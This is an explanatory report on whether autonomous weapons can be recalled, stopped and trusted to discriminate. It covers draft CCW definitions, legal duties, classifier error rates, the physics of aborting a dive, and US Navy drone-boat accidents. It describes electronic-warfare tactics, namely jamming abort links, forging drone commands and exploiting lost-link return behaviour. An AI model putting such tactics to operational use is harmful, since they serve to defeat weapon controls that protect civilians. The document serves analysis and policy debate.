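# Whether autonomous weapons can be recalled, stopped and trusted to tell combatants from civilians

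## What autonomous weapons are and where the three requirements come from

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it finds and attacks targets without a human carrying out the steps in between. Such weapons are older than artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the usual definitions include landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, all of which have existed for decades. Cheap drones with cameras and image classifiers have widened the range of things these weapons can look for, including people. Since 2014, states have been discussing in Geneva whether autonomous weapons need their own rules.

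Much of that discussion concerns three demands. A human should be able to recall the weapon after launch. Someone or something should be able to stop an attack that has begun and leave the weapon harmless. And the weapon should attack only the people and objects the law allows. Whether any weapon in service reliably meets all three is a matter of engineering and evidence, but the answer depends first on which weapons count as autonomous and on who, if anyone, has made the demands binding.

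### Which weapons count

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 states parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its members handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other parts which "can identify, select, and engage a target" (that is, attack it) without a human operator intervening in any of these steps. Under two accompanying notes, a weapon still counts if a human sets the parameters of the target beforehand (tracked armoured vehicles in a certain valley, for example) or if its user sends it only to destroy equipment, despite the word "lethal".

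Terminal guidance falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a human has already identified and selected the target. An operator flies a drone towards a particular vehicle and marks it on the screen, and software steers the last stretch of the flight. In American usage, such weapons are called semi-autonomous. S.4697, a Senate bill now before the U.S. Congress, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets, or specific target groups, that a human operator has already selected. Under the bill, the weapon may still acquire, track and identify potential targets by itself. Whether a drone counts as autonomous therefore depends much more on who selected the target than on how much software it carries.

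A weapon can count as autonomous even if an operator supervises it. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that after activation "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and it expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. Lundgren and Wood quote this version as the model of the standard view. A missile-defence battery that can fire without its crew is therefore an autonomous weapon even when the crew is watching the screen, though their veto may make it safer.

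The hard cases lie between these two. In the last week of August 2026 the group was arguing over a sentence that excludes from the definition weapons sent against a specific target, or group of targets, that humans have chosen. Fire-and-forget missiles were the usual example. Ireland called the sentence a loophole, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), because the operator's assessment of the target becomes outdated as the weapon travels further and longer. Bangladesh wanted the words "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have determined every target. The chair kept his wording but stated for the record on 4 September, in a session the United Nations also transcribed, that the exclusion covers a group the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. Under his interpretation,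 a weapon stays within the definition if the attackers name only a category and the weapon decides which members to attack.

That deals with the most obvious abuse, but not with Ireland's concern. A formation that someone identified at noon may have surrendered or driven away by one o'clock. A missile already heading towards it does not count as an autonomous weapon, but the case for being able to recall it is just as strong.

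The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 with a changed definition. The system must now be capable of attacking a target "in a way that results in loss of life", and its parts need only be "operating together". Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), doubts the chair's assurance that the second change makes no difference. In a network of sensors, processors and launchers, one node may find the target, a second confirm it and a third fire, and the roles can change from one attack to the next. Nobody can then say in advance exactly which components make up the weapon, or which one an order to stop would have to reach. Lundgren and Wood object that the definition is too broad, since an interceptor built to destroy missiles can also kill people with falling debris. The chair had openly accepted that breadth because, on his reading,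 a system's capabilities matter, whatever its designers meant it for.

### One attack from launch to strike

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to dive on. Before launch, the crew load a search area, a time limit and a target profile, which is the pattern of sensor readings that the weapon will treat as a target. The weapon flies to the area and scans the ground with a camera or some other sensor. Detection happens when the software marks part of the picture as an object worth examining. Classification then puts that object in a category, such as truck, tank or person, usually with a score for how well it fits. Selection happens when the weapon picks one of the objects that match the profile to attack. The strike is the dive and the explosion.

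With terminal guidance, a human performs every step up to and including target selection. In an operator-supervised weapon, software performs those steps, and the operator can veto the target if the radio link is working and there is enough time between selection and strike to notice a mistake.

The three requirements apply to different stages of this sequence. *Combatant discrimination*, telling lawful targets from other people, depends on the profile and on every step from detection to selection. It is difficult from the start because a profile consists of shapes, heat or radio emissions rather than legal status. *Recall* is a human order, sent after launch, that makes the weapon return, divert or hold, and it is most useful during the search. *Force termination* means ending an attack already begun, by order or by an on-board rule, and leaving the weapon harmless. Leaving it harmless matters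 even when the weapon has attacked nobody, because a munition that runs out of battery in flight comes down with a live warhead.

### Who requires what

The three requirements come from four sources, because no single document sets them out as one test. The sources differ considerably in authority.

The laws of war (international humanitarian law) are the only binding source of the three requirements. Combatant discrimination rests firmly on the rule that every party to a conflict must direct its attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Force termination comes from the duty to cancel or suspend an attack if its target turns out to be unlawful. Both duties fall on people; according to the December draft, the law imposes its obligations on states, parties and individuals, "not on machines". No rule requires recall, and artillery shells are lawful even though they cannot be called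 back. At most, the law implies that a commander who will be unable to recall a weapon must be surer before launching it. Much of the detail is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Türkiye is a party to the protocol, but the core duty to spare civilians binds both as customary law.

Directive 3000.09 is a US Department of Defense policy, which the department can rewrite. The 2023 version requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or seek further operator input. This is the closest any of the four documents comes to a rule that the weapon itself must break off an attack. A weapon that stops by itself would comply, so the directive does not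 require that operators be able to recall it.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. Its commitments, which are not legally binding, include safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that starts behaving in unintended ways.

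The expert group's text is a proposal. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on states to complete it "with a view to future negotiations", and Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations. It is still the most comprehensive text. Under the December version, users of autonomous weapons must respect distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself, and ensure it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement.

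They should also restrict these weapons to "military objects", which would make the third requirement much easier to meet. A weapon that targets only tanks or radars never has to decide whether a person is a soldier, although it still has to avoid a school bus that looks like a lorry. The International Committee of the Red Cross would make this restriction binding law. In its August 2026 working paper for the group's last session, it recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly (ICRC, 2026).

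None of the four sets a numerical pass mark, such as a maximum share of civilians that a classifier may mistake for targets or a number of seconds within which an order to stop must take effect. Under the December draft, states should test their weapons, including in realistic simulations, so that commanders and operators understand what the weapons can and cannot do. A lawyer might defend the absence of numbers because the law judges each attack on what its planners knew and could do at the time, but without numbers engineers have no specification to build to.

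During the final negotiations, on 3 September 2026, Armenia was still welcoming the draft's safeguards on reliability. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the version the group adopted the next day no longer mentioned reliability, predictability, explainability or traceability. None of the four words appears in the December draft either, so they must have been added and then removed during 2026.

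### The "and/or" in the deactivation clause

Under paragraph III.7.D of the December draft, states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

The "and/or" means that a weapon needs to meet only half of the requirement. A loitering munition with no radio receiver would satisfy the wording if it had a timer that destroyed it forty minutes after launch, because the timer is a self-destruct mechanism. But nobody could call the munition back during those forty minutes, and the timer would not stop it from hitting a bus in the third minute.

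The loose wording has some merit, because a rule that relied on human deactivation alone would fail whenever jamming or a hill blocked the order to stop. A timer would still work because it needs no link. A plain "and" would also have covered weapons both in and out of contact, but it would have ruled out every autonomous weapon that has no receiver.

Even the first half of the clause falls short of recall. Deactivating a drone in flight brings it down wherever it is, while recalling it brings it home or makes it wait. The draft does not specify who must be able to deactivate the weapon or what "timely" is measured against. It also uses "should" for the whole list of measures, which makes them recommendations rather than requirements.

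The munition with no receiver probably satisfies the draft's other paragraphs too. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and for those responsible to be able to control a weapon's effects. The examples that follow are limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks, all of which a crew can set before launch, although one could argue that nobody controls the effects of a weapon they cannot reach. Türkiye also put on record its view that the references to control in the September text do not mean constant direct human control at every phase of use.

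The discussion above concerns the December 2025 wording. The UN disarmament office's documents page (UNODA, 2026) lists three more drafts before the final report, from June, July and September 2026, and any of them may have changed the clause. Late changes elsewhere mostly loosened the text. The losses Human Rights Watch lists include the removal of references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and a narrowing from international law as a whole to the laws of war. The chair also removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" risked watering down obligations they already had. The final report does affirm that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

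Jurist reported that on 21 November 2026 the convention's Seventh Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because the convention works by consensus and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether that instrument will be legally binding.

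### Two meanings of "recall", and three error rates

In machine-learning papers, "recall" means the share of real targets that a classifier finds, not the ability to call a weapon back. A drone maker could therefore truthfully advertise a recall of 95% for a weapon that nobody can contact after launch. A plainer name for this measure is the *detection rate*.

It is one of three figures that describe how well a classifier sorts targets from everything else. All three are calculated by counting four outcomes. The numbers below are invented for an example with 1,000 vehicles on a road, 20 of them military.

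| | Classifier labels it a target | Classifier does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Military vehicle (20)** | 18 hits | 2 misses |
| **Civilian vehicle (980)** | 49 false alarms | 931 correct rejections |

The detection rate is hits divided by all real targets, 18 out of 20, or 90%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of non-targets that the classifier labels as targets, 49 out of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of labelled targets that are real. The classifier labelled 67 vehicles as targets and was right about 18, so its precision is about 27%. A weapon that attacked all 67 would hit nearly three civilian vehicles for each military one, even though the classifier's detection and false alarm rates look respectable.

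Precision is low here because so few of the vehicles on the road are military. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were military and the other two rates stayed the same, the classifier would score 450 hits and 25 false alarms, a precision of about 95%. A manufacturer who quotes precision without giving the mix of vehicles in the test therefore tells a buyer very little about what the weapon would do on a different road.

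## Calling a weapon back after launch

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition at three lorries, and ten minutes later headquarters finds out that the lorries are carrying flour. The crew can call the munition back only if its radio still works, there is still time, and its designers gave it a way to break off the attack. In this case the munition only has to receive an order, but if headquarters had not found out, it would also have had to send back pictures, and somebody would have had to recognise what they showed.

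An abort order is only a few bytes long, so a transmitter can repeat it until it gets through interference that would make live video unusable. After a ceasefire, the order may therefore still reach a weapon whose video feed the crew has lost. The crew still needs a reply, because without one it can't tell whether the order arrived.

A good link is also of little use if the operator is overloaded. Bode and Watts (2023), who examined 24 loitering munitions from open sources in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, note that the manufacturer WB Group advertises a single operator controlling up to ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. If several dive together, that operator can hardly check the picture from each one before impact. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, an investigation of Russian weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, summarises research by the UN's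 disarmament institute. That research found that human control depends on much more than a cancel button, including the interface, the operator's training, the difficulty of the task and the time available.

### Return, divert or hold

Returning is the hardest of the three. The weapon must keep enough battery or fuel for the flight back, and the crew must be able to land it with a live warhead on board. SkyStriker, an Israeli loitering munition, covers 20 km in ten minutes and can then circle for one or two hours, depending on its warhead, according to Elbit Systems' *SkyStriker* (2025). A crew who want it back from that distance must set aside about ten minutes of battery. Recovery is an optional extra, and Elbit Systems' *Flies Like a UAS, Strikes Like a Missile* presents reuse by parachute mainly as a way to train crews and save money.

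The American Switchblade 300, which fits in a backpack, cannot return after launch. It can circle for around 20 minutes, and the crew can destroy it in the air if the battery is running out and they have found no target, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Holding such a weapon is easy because it normally circles, but holding only postpones the decision. Diverting means sending the weapon elsewhere, such as to another target or an empty field.

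A one-way attack drone such as the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 flies to coordinates that its crew loaded before launch. It is a small aeroplane, so its shape allows it to circle or turn round, but it needs a receiver and software that accepts the order. Bode and Watts could establish only that the Shahed can "possibly" take new coordinates in flight. Even if it turned back, it would have no safe way to land.

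Most missiles have fewer options still. The Javelin anti-tank missile has no ability to loiter and a range of about 4 km, as a comparison in The War Zone's *Tank-Busting Switchblade 400 Joins AeroVironment's Family Of Kamikaze Drones* points out. A missile with a data link could steer away from its target and hit the ground elsewhere, but it could not wait or come back. (Cruise missiles have wings and a jet engine, so physically they are closer to one-way drones.)

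### What manufacturers promise

Most of the 24 munitions that Bode and Watts examined have an advertised or reported "abort/wave-off" function, which lets the operator cancel a strike and return the munition to circling. AeroVironment, which makes Switchblade, has patented its version. The company's datasheet *Switchblade 300 Block 20* (2025) lists the function along with the ability to "recommit", or attack again. For the larger Switchblade 600, ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020) repeats the claim that operators who see non-combatants near the target can abort "at any time".

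For the programme that bought Switchblade, the US Army required that an operator be able to wave the weapon off four seconds before impact and that the weapon then disarm itself automatically. GlobalSecurity.org's page *Switchblade* reproduces the requirement.

Harop, a much bigger munition from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), can search for targets for nine hours. A remote operator supervises it, and the attack "may be aborted if required", according to IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025). The brochure also says that Harop overcomes communication problems because it is immune to satellite-navigation jamming. That immunity keeps the weapon on course, but it doesn't protect an abort order, which travels over a command link that an enemy can jam separately. IAI made a stronger promise for the related Mini Harpy, quoted by Janes as "cessation of attack at any stage".

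There is little public evidence that crews have used these functions. American operators reportedly waved off more than a dozen Switchblade strikes in the weapon's early years to avoid hitting civilians. This is evidence that wave-off can work, but the crews were mostly fighting insurgents with little ability to jam the weapons, and a success rate can't be calculated from successes alone. For Harop, IsraelDefense's *Successful Flight Demonstrations for IAI's HAROP Loitering Munitions* (2015) mentions abort as a feature of the control shelter, but the flights it describes ended in attacks, with the munition circling for several hours and then diving onto its target. Air University's *Army's 1st Cavalry Division Conducts First Switchblade 600 Live Fire Exercise* likewise lists wave-off as something operators can do. Bode and Watts concluded that open sources are not enough to establish how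 crews operate such weapons in combat.

With most of these munitions, the operator chooses or approves the target and so needs a working link to attack. Their abort functions are much weaker evidence about whether an operator could call back a weapon that can find and attack targets after losing its link.

### The last few seconds

An operator cannot literally call a weapon back "at any time". Suppose a munition is diving at 30 metres per second towards a parked van when a child walks out from behind it. Sending the picture to the operator and the order back takes, say, 0.5 seconds in total, during which the weapon travels 15 m. The operator needs 2 seconds to notice, decide and press the button, during which it travels another 60 m. The weapon then needs 20 m to turn away. An order can therefore prevent the strike only if the child appears when the weapon is at least 95 m away, about 3.2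 seconds before impact.

In general:

*minimum distance = speed × (link delay + reaction time) + turning distance*

A faster weapon covers more ground while the operator reacts, and it also needs more room to turn. If its wings can produce only a certain sideways acceleration, its turning radius grows with the square of its speed. The table uses a reaction time of 2 seconds throughout and shows the result with and without that effect. Switchblade 300's top speed is about 45 m/s, and SkyStriker can dive at up to 300 knots, or 154 m/s.

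| Speed | Link delay | Warning needed if turning always takes 20 m | Warning needed if turning distance grows with speed squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 0.5 s | 95 m (3.2 s) | 95 m (3.2 s) |
| 30 m/s | 1.5 s | 125 m (4.2 s) | 125 m (4.2 s) |
| 45 m/s | 0.5 s | 133 m (2.9 s) | 158 m (3.5 s) |
| 154 m/s | 0.5 s | 405 m (2.6 s) | 912 m (5.9 s) |

These figures are illustrative, since the manufacturers' brochures give neither link delays nor turning distances, but they help in interpreting the claims. According to Army Technology's *SkyStriker Tactical Loitering Munition, Israel*, a SkyStriker operator can cancel a strike up to two seconds before impact. In the example, link delay and reaction take 2.5 seconds, so the claim makes sense only if the two seconds are counted from when the operator presses the button. The child would then have to appear more than four seconds before impact,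 when a munition at full diving speed is still over 600 m away.

The Army's figures for Switchblade also leave little time to stop a strike. At minimum, the Army required that an operator be able to recognise a person from 250 m in clear daylight. The current model covers that distance in 5.6 seconds at top speed. The wave-off takes four seconds, which leaves the operator 1.6 seconds to see the person, decide that the strike must stop and give the order. At cruising speed the operator would have 4.9 seconds, which is enough for a quick operator. The Army's preferred figure of 500 m would allow 7.2 seconds even at top speed. The requirement predates the current model, whose cameras may well exceed it. But it covered only recognising that something is a person, and recognising a civilian takes longer.

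### How links break

A jammer transmits noise or competing signals on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone's receiver can't pick out its orders. Defenders have an advantage because they can place a jammer near the target, and radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If a drone is 20 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal arrives 400 times as strong. Directional antennas and signals designed to resist jamming change this ratio, but it still shifts in the jammer's favour as the drone flies away from its operator and towards the jammer.

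Video travels in the opposite direction from commands, to a receiver near the operator and often far from the jammer. An operator may therefore see a mistake clearly but have no way to stop it.

An enemy may also send false orders. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) interviewed a Ukrainian officer whose unit impersonates Russian drone operators. For a while, his soldiers exploited a command that told a drone to reconnect. The drone disconnected from its real controller, failed to find another and fell to the ground. Recall orders carry the same risk, because an enemy would want to forge any command that can call off an attack. The receiver has to reject forgeries without rejecting genuine orders that arrive garbled.

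Hills, buildings and distance can cut the link to a weapon without any enemy action. Switchblade 300 originally had a range of only 10 km because its antenna needed a direct line of sight and terrain got in the way, according to Janes (2021). The link is easier to block when the weapon dives towards its target. Even over flat ground, the curve of the Earth blocks the signal between an antenna two metres above the ground and a drone 30 km away once the drone drops below about 35 m. Trees and houses block it sooner. The link can therefore fail during the seconds when a late abort order would have to arrive.

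There seems to be no public rate for how often drones in Ukraine lost contact in 2025 or 2026. The widely repeated figure of 10,000 Ukrainian drones lost each month to electronic warfare dates from spring 2023. It also includes drones sent off course by false navigation signals, and it cannot be converted to a rate without a count of flights.

The equipment soldiers buy is better evidence of how reliable radio links are. Vivdych (2026) reported in September, in *20% to 70%*, that drones trailing a fibre-optic cable now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. An army would be unlikely to tie most of its drones to cables if ordinary radio were dependable. The shift indicates a serious problem with radio links at the front, but it does not show that 70% of radio drones would lose contact, and conditions may differ for long-range weapons.

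### Autonomy as insurance against a broken link

Designers often add autonomy because they expect the link to the operator to fail. AeroVironment's chief executive, whom Bode and Watts quote, promised that greater autonomy would "minimize the ability of electronic countermeasures to affect our loitering missile systems". The simplest version is terminal guidance, which carries a drone through the jamming around a target its operator has already chosen. By that point the operator may be unable to change the target.

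The incentive to do without a communications link is stronger with full autonomy. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN explain that a long-range weapon can attack moving targets in a chosen area only if it has a satellite network such as Starlink, a chain of relays, or the ability to find targets by itself. Otherwise it can only attack places whose coordinates its crew already know. They argue that this is why Russia is pursuing full autonomy. A military that lacks good long-distance communications can buy a weapon that does not need them, but it loses the ability to recall that weapon after launch.

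A weapon can attack by itself when it is out of contact and still obey any order that gets through. On a 40-minute flight, the crew might have good contact for the first half hour and none near the target. They could then call the weapon back because of an early ceasefire or a corrected intelligence report, but not because a school bus appeared at the end. Recall requires a receiver, but designers have a reason to omit it once the weapon can complete its mission without one, because it adds weight and cost and could let in false commands. Some Russian drones already fly without an antenna.

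A more cautious designer could program the weapon to turn back or wait when it loses contact. Such *lost-link behaviour* protects people whom the crew can no longer see, but the enemy can exploit it. Laichter and Moroziuk report that some drones respond to jamming by returning to the last place where they had a stable signal. The Ukrainian unit switches its jammer on until the drone turns round, then off until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. This gives attackers a strong reason to use drones that keep going when they lose contact. Commanders are therefore most likely to keep the ability to recall weapons if they are willing to lose some weapons and miss some targets.

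### Cables, relays and better radios

Fibre-optic control comes closest to solving the problem at short range. As it flies, the drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries video and orders as light, so there is no radio signal to jam. The connection can last until impact, even behind a hill or inside a building. But the drone can go no further than its cable, has to carry the spool, and loses contact if the cable snags or breaks. A munition such as Harop, which can fly for nine hours, could not work this way. Fibre also mostly helps weapons that a person is already steering. It makes recalling them reliable and removes one of the main reasons to make them autonomous, which is good, but it does not make autonomous weapons recallable.

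Relays extend radio range and carry signals around hills. Janes described a relay on the Jump 20, an unmanned aircraft that can launch a Switchblade 300 and then pass signals to it from higher up. Newer Switchblade models use networked radios that forward one another's messages, and AeroVironment's *AV Receives $186 Million U.S. Army Delivery Order for Next Generation Switchblade* (2026) attributes longer "handoff ranges" to these radios. Seapower's *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munitions* gives a relay range of more than 100 km for the latest Switchblade 600.

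Every relay gives the enemy another target to jam or shoot down, and it may add delay. In an extra half second, a weapon travels 15 m at 30 m/s and 77 m at SkyStriker's diving speed. Switchblade 400 reaches about 65 km by passing control to an operator nearer the target, according to The War Zone, so a commander who changes their mind has to reach that second operator in time. Satellite links can reach over hills, but they depend on a network that may itself fail. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that in October 2026, disruptions to Starlink were threatening Ukraine's progress in intercepting jet-powered drones.

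One way to resist jamming is to hop between frequencies, as Switchblade 300's radio link does. Both ends know the pattern, but a jammer must guess the next frequency or spread its power thinly across all of them. The link is also strongly encrypted. Encryption can keep the enemy from reading messages and, with proper authentication, from forging them, but it doesn't help an order get through jamming. A powerful enough jammer close to the target can still drown out the signal, and both sides keep adapting. "Any advantage you get is temporary," the electronic-warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk. A recall function that has passed its tests may need retesting within months against the enemy's newer jammers.

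## Ending an attack and leaving the weapon harmless

Once jamming or a hill has cut the link to a weapon, only rules and devices already on board can end its attack. The law on stopping attacks rests on the assumption that somebody is watching. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I obliges attackers to call off or pause an attack once it becomes apparent that they are aiming at something other than a military objective, that the target has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

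### Apparent to whom?

An operator with a video feed can carry out this duty. But a munition might be out of contact and searching for armoured vehicles when, twenty minutes into its flight, a column of refugees comes alongside the vehicles. Its camera would record the refugees, but nobody would see the footage, so the danger would not become apparent to anyone.

On a literal reading, the article then requires nothing, and an army could escape the duty by buying weapons that nobody can watch. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. If the crew could have sent a drone with a working video link, the law may require them to send it. Instructions given before the attack are also not enough by themselves, because the duty to cancel continues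 during the attack.

Much depends on the word "feasible", which means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. Where jamming blocks every video link, the alternative may be an artillery barrage, which nobody can recall either. The ICRC's argument is much weaker in that case, and a munition that ends its attack after fifteen minutes might even be a more careful choice than the barrage.

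Some lawyers argue that Article 57 does not require human judgement. If they are right, a good enough sensor and program might satisfy it. The ICRC disagrees, holding that a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuse does not by itself fulfil a commander's duty to take precautions. The commander has to make the judgement when activating the weapon, and it has to cover every strike that anything might trigger, anywhere in the search area, until the weapon stops.

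Time and area limits therefore matter legally as well as technically, because they reduce what the commander has to foresee. A crude measure of that burden is area multiplied by time. A munition that searches 4 square kilometres for half an hour covers 2 square-kilometre-hours, while one that searches 100 square kilometres for six hours covers 600. By this measure, the second commander has 300 times as much to foresee, and more of it lies far in the future.

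### Triggers and end states

An on-board stopping rule consists of a trigger, such as a clock running out, and an end state, such as an exploded warhead. Manufacturers and diplomats often list the two together, which hides when one is missing. A time limit, for example, ends the search but doesn't determine what happens to the explosives.

The CCW's *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, a treaty on landmines and booby-traps, defines three terms that reappear in the drafts on autonomous weapons. Self-destruction destroys the munition automatically. Self-neutralisation uses a built-in mechanism to make it inoperable. Self-deactivation makes it inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out.

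| Means of stopping | What triggers it | State of the weapon afterwards | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A clock | Depends on the end state paired with it | The wrong strike happens before time is up |
| Area limit | The weapon's measured position | Depends on the end state paired with it | The measured position is wrong |
| Lost-link behaviour | No valid signal for a set period | Circling, returning, landed, destroyed or still attacking | An enemy triggers it by jamming |
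| Self-destruction | A clock, a boundary, a low battery or an order | In pieces | The charge fails to explode, or explodes near people |
| Self-neutralisation | The same kinds of trigger | Whole and inoperable, with its explosive still inside | The mechanism sticks, and nobody can tell from outside |
| Self-deactivation | An essential component runs out | Whole and inoperable, with its explosive still inside | The component lasts longer than expected |

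The clock is the most dependable trigger because engineers can test it on a bench and an enemy can't jam it. But it responds only to time. It may also run out during the last second of a dive, so designers must decide in advance whether the weapon then pulls up, explodes in the air or carries on.

An area limit depends on the accuracy of the weapon's navigation. False satellite signals can make a weapon register its position as inside the permitted box when it is over the next village. Without satellites, a weapon can estimate its position from its own motion, but the error grows with distance. If the error were 1% of the distance flown, a figure chosen only for illustration, the weapon could be 300 m from its estimated position after 30 km. To allow for this, the crew would have to move each side of a 2 km by 2 km box inward by 300 m, leaving 1.4 km by 1.4 km, or about half the original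 area. The margin also has to allow for the blast, since a munition that explodes just inside the boundary can injure people outside it.

A lost-link rule needs a waiting period because radio links often drop out briefly. A munition flying at 45 m/s covers 90 m during a two-second wait and 1,350 m during a thirty-second wait. Crews will lose many missions to passing interference if the wait is short, but the weapon may reach its target before the rule takes effect if the wait is long. The rule also does nothing when the link is working but the operator is looking at another screen.

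Self-deactivation suits mines better than aircraft. A mine stays where it is when its battery dies, but an aircraft that loses power falls, and its warhead may stay live if the fuse has its own power supply. Even a properly neutralised munition is not completely harmless, because someone can still remove the explosive and use it.

### Stopping rules that depend on the scene

None of these simple triggers would have protected the refugees. To protect them, the weapon would need a rule such as "break off if civilians are near the target", and software that could recognise civilians.

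Such a rule addresses the harm directly, but the software that checks the scene may share the faults of the software that chose the target. If a munition wrongly selected a civilian lorry in 100 cases, an independent check that catches 90% of errors would leave 10 wrong strikes. But if the same shadow or camera angle misled both programs in 60 of those cases, the check would catch 90% of the other 40, leaving 64 wrong strikes. Adding a different sensor might help if the two sensors rarely fail together.

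The enemy can also exploit scene-based rules. If a munition breaks off whenever it detects a red cross, soldiers can paint one on a tank. That is illegal, but designers who expect it may make the rule harder to trigger, which would put real ambulances at greater risk.

A sensible designer would use both kinds of rule. The time limit and the boundary cap the damage when the software misreads the scene, and the scene-based rule may prevent some wrong strikes within those limits. But only the time limit and the boundary can be relied on without first establishing how well the weapon recognises what is in front of it.

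### No end state is always safe

If a munition reaches its time limit above a crowded market, self-destruction would drop fragments on the crowd, landing would leave a live warhead among the stalls, and continuing the attack might hit something that stopped being a lawful target ten minutes earlier. Above a ploughed field, self-destruction would clearly be the best of the three options.

The crew can reduce the problem by choosing a disposal point before launch, such as a lake or an empty hillside, and reserving enough battery to reach it. This works as long as the navigation works and the place is still empty, but not if the weapon is damaged or in the last seconds of a dive.

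American rocket launches are a useful comparison because their operators destroy vehicles that go off course. They can do so fairly safely because they prepare the hazard areas before flight. Federal launch rules published by eCFR, the government's online edition of US regulations, require them to publicise, survey, control or evacuate those areas as far as safety requires. Draft guidance in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) also requires operators to assess the risk both when the safety system fails and when it works properly, since the destruction itself might hurt people. A crew attacking a town 20 km behind enemy lines cannot evacuate it or survey it well.

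### The Navy's drone boats

In mid-2025, the US Navy had three accidents in a few months while testing autonomous boats off California. The boats were not attacking anything, and Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, notes that the programme's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel. But the accidents are good evidence of what happens when people try to stop a machine that goes wrong.

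In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Even this apparently safe default created a hazard, because it left dead boats in the path of other vessels. Crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software. The Navy maintained that it had handled the exercise safely. According to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*, Anduril, which made the software, replied that such problems are typical of weapons development and do not indicate an underlying flaw.

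In the second accident, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of harbour when the drone accelerated past it and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The Navy told DefenseScoop, in *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, that an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on. Manson adds that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on the boat's autonomy mode. In that mode, the drone had to stay 80 metres away from every other object, but it was tied to the support boat. It sped off, swerved from side to side and then turned back towards the captain in the water. Another captain steered his own vessel between them, and a third boat picked up the man in the water. The incident lasted about three minutes.

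The keep-away rule was reasonable for open water, but its designers had apparently not allowed for a tow rope. With the rope attached, the rule made the boat more dangerous. The captain, who was closest to the danger and understood it best, had no way to take control. Afterwards the programme added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Both fixes are sensible for a boat in harbour, but a physical lock on a flying munition protects the launch crew and can't help anyone after take-off.

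The third accident, in July, involved two drone boats from rival manufacturers. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat stalled and the other rammed it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes video of the stalled boat drifting as the other approaches at high speed. Stopping one machine in a group is therefore not enough if the others keep moving and fail to avoid it.

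A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error caused the June and July accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. The Pentagon unit that had bought the technology paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they do not count successful runs, and the software has probably changed since. Still, the accidents happened during trials in home waters with no enemy interfering, and boats are easier to stop than aircraft because they stay afloat without power.

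### Numbers for mines and rockets

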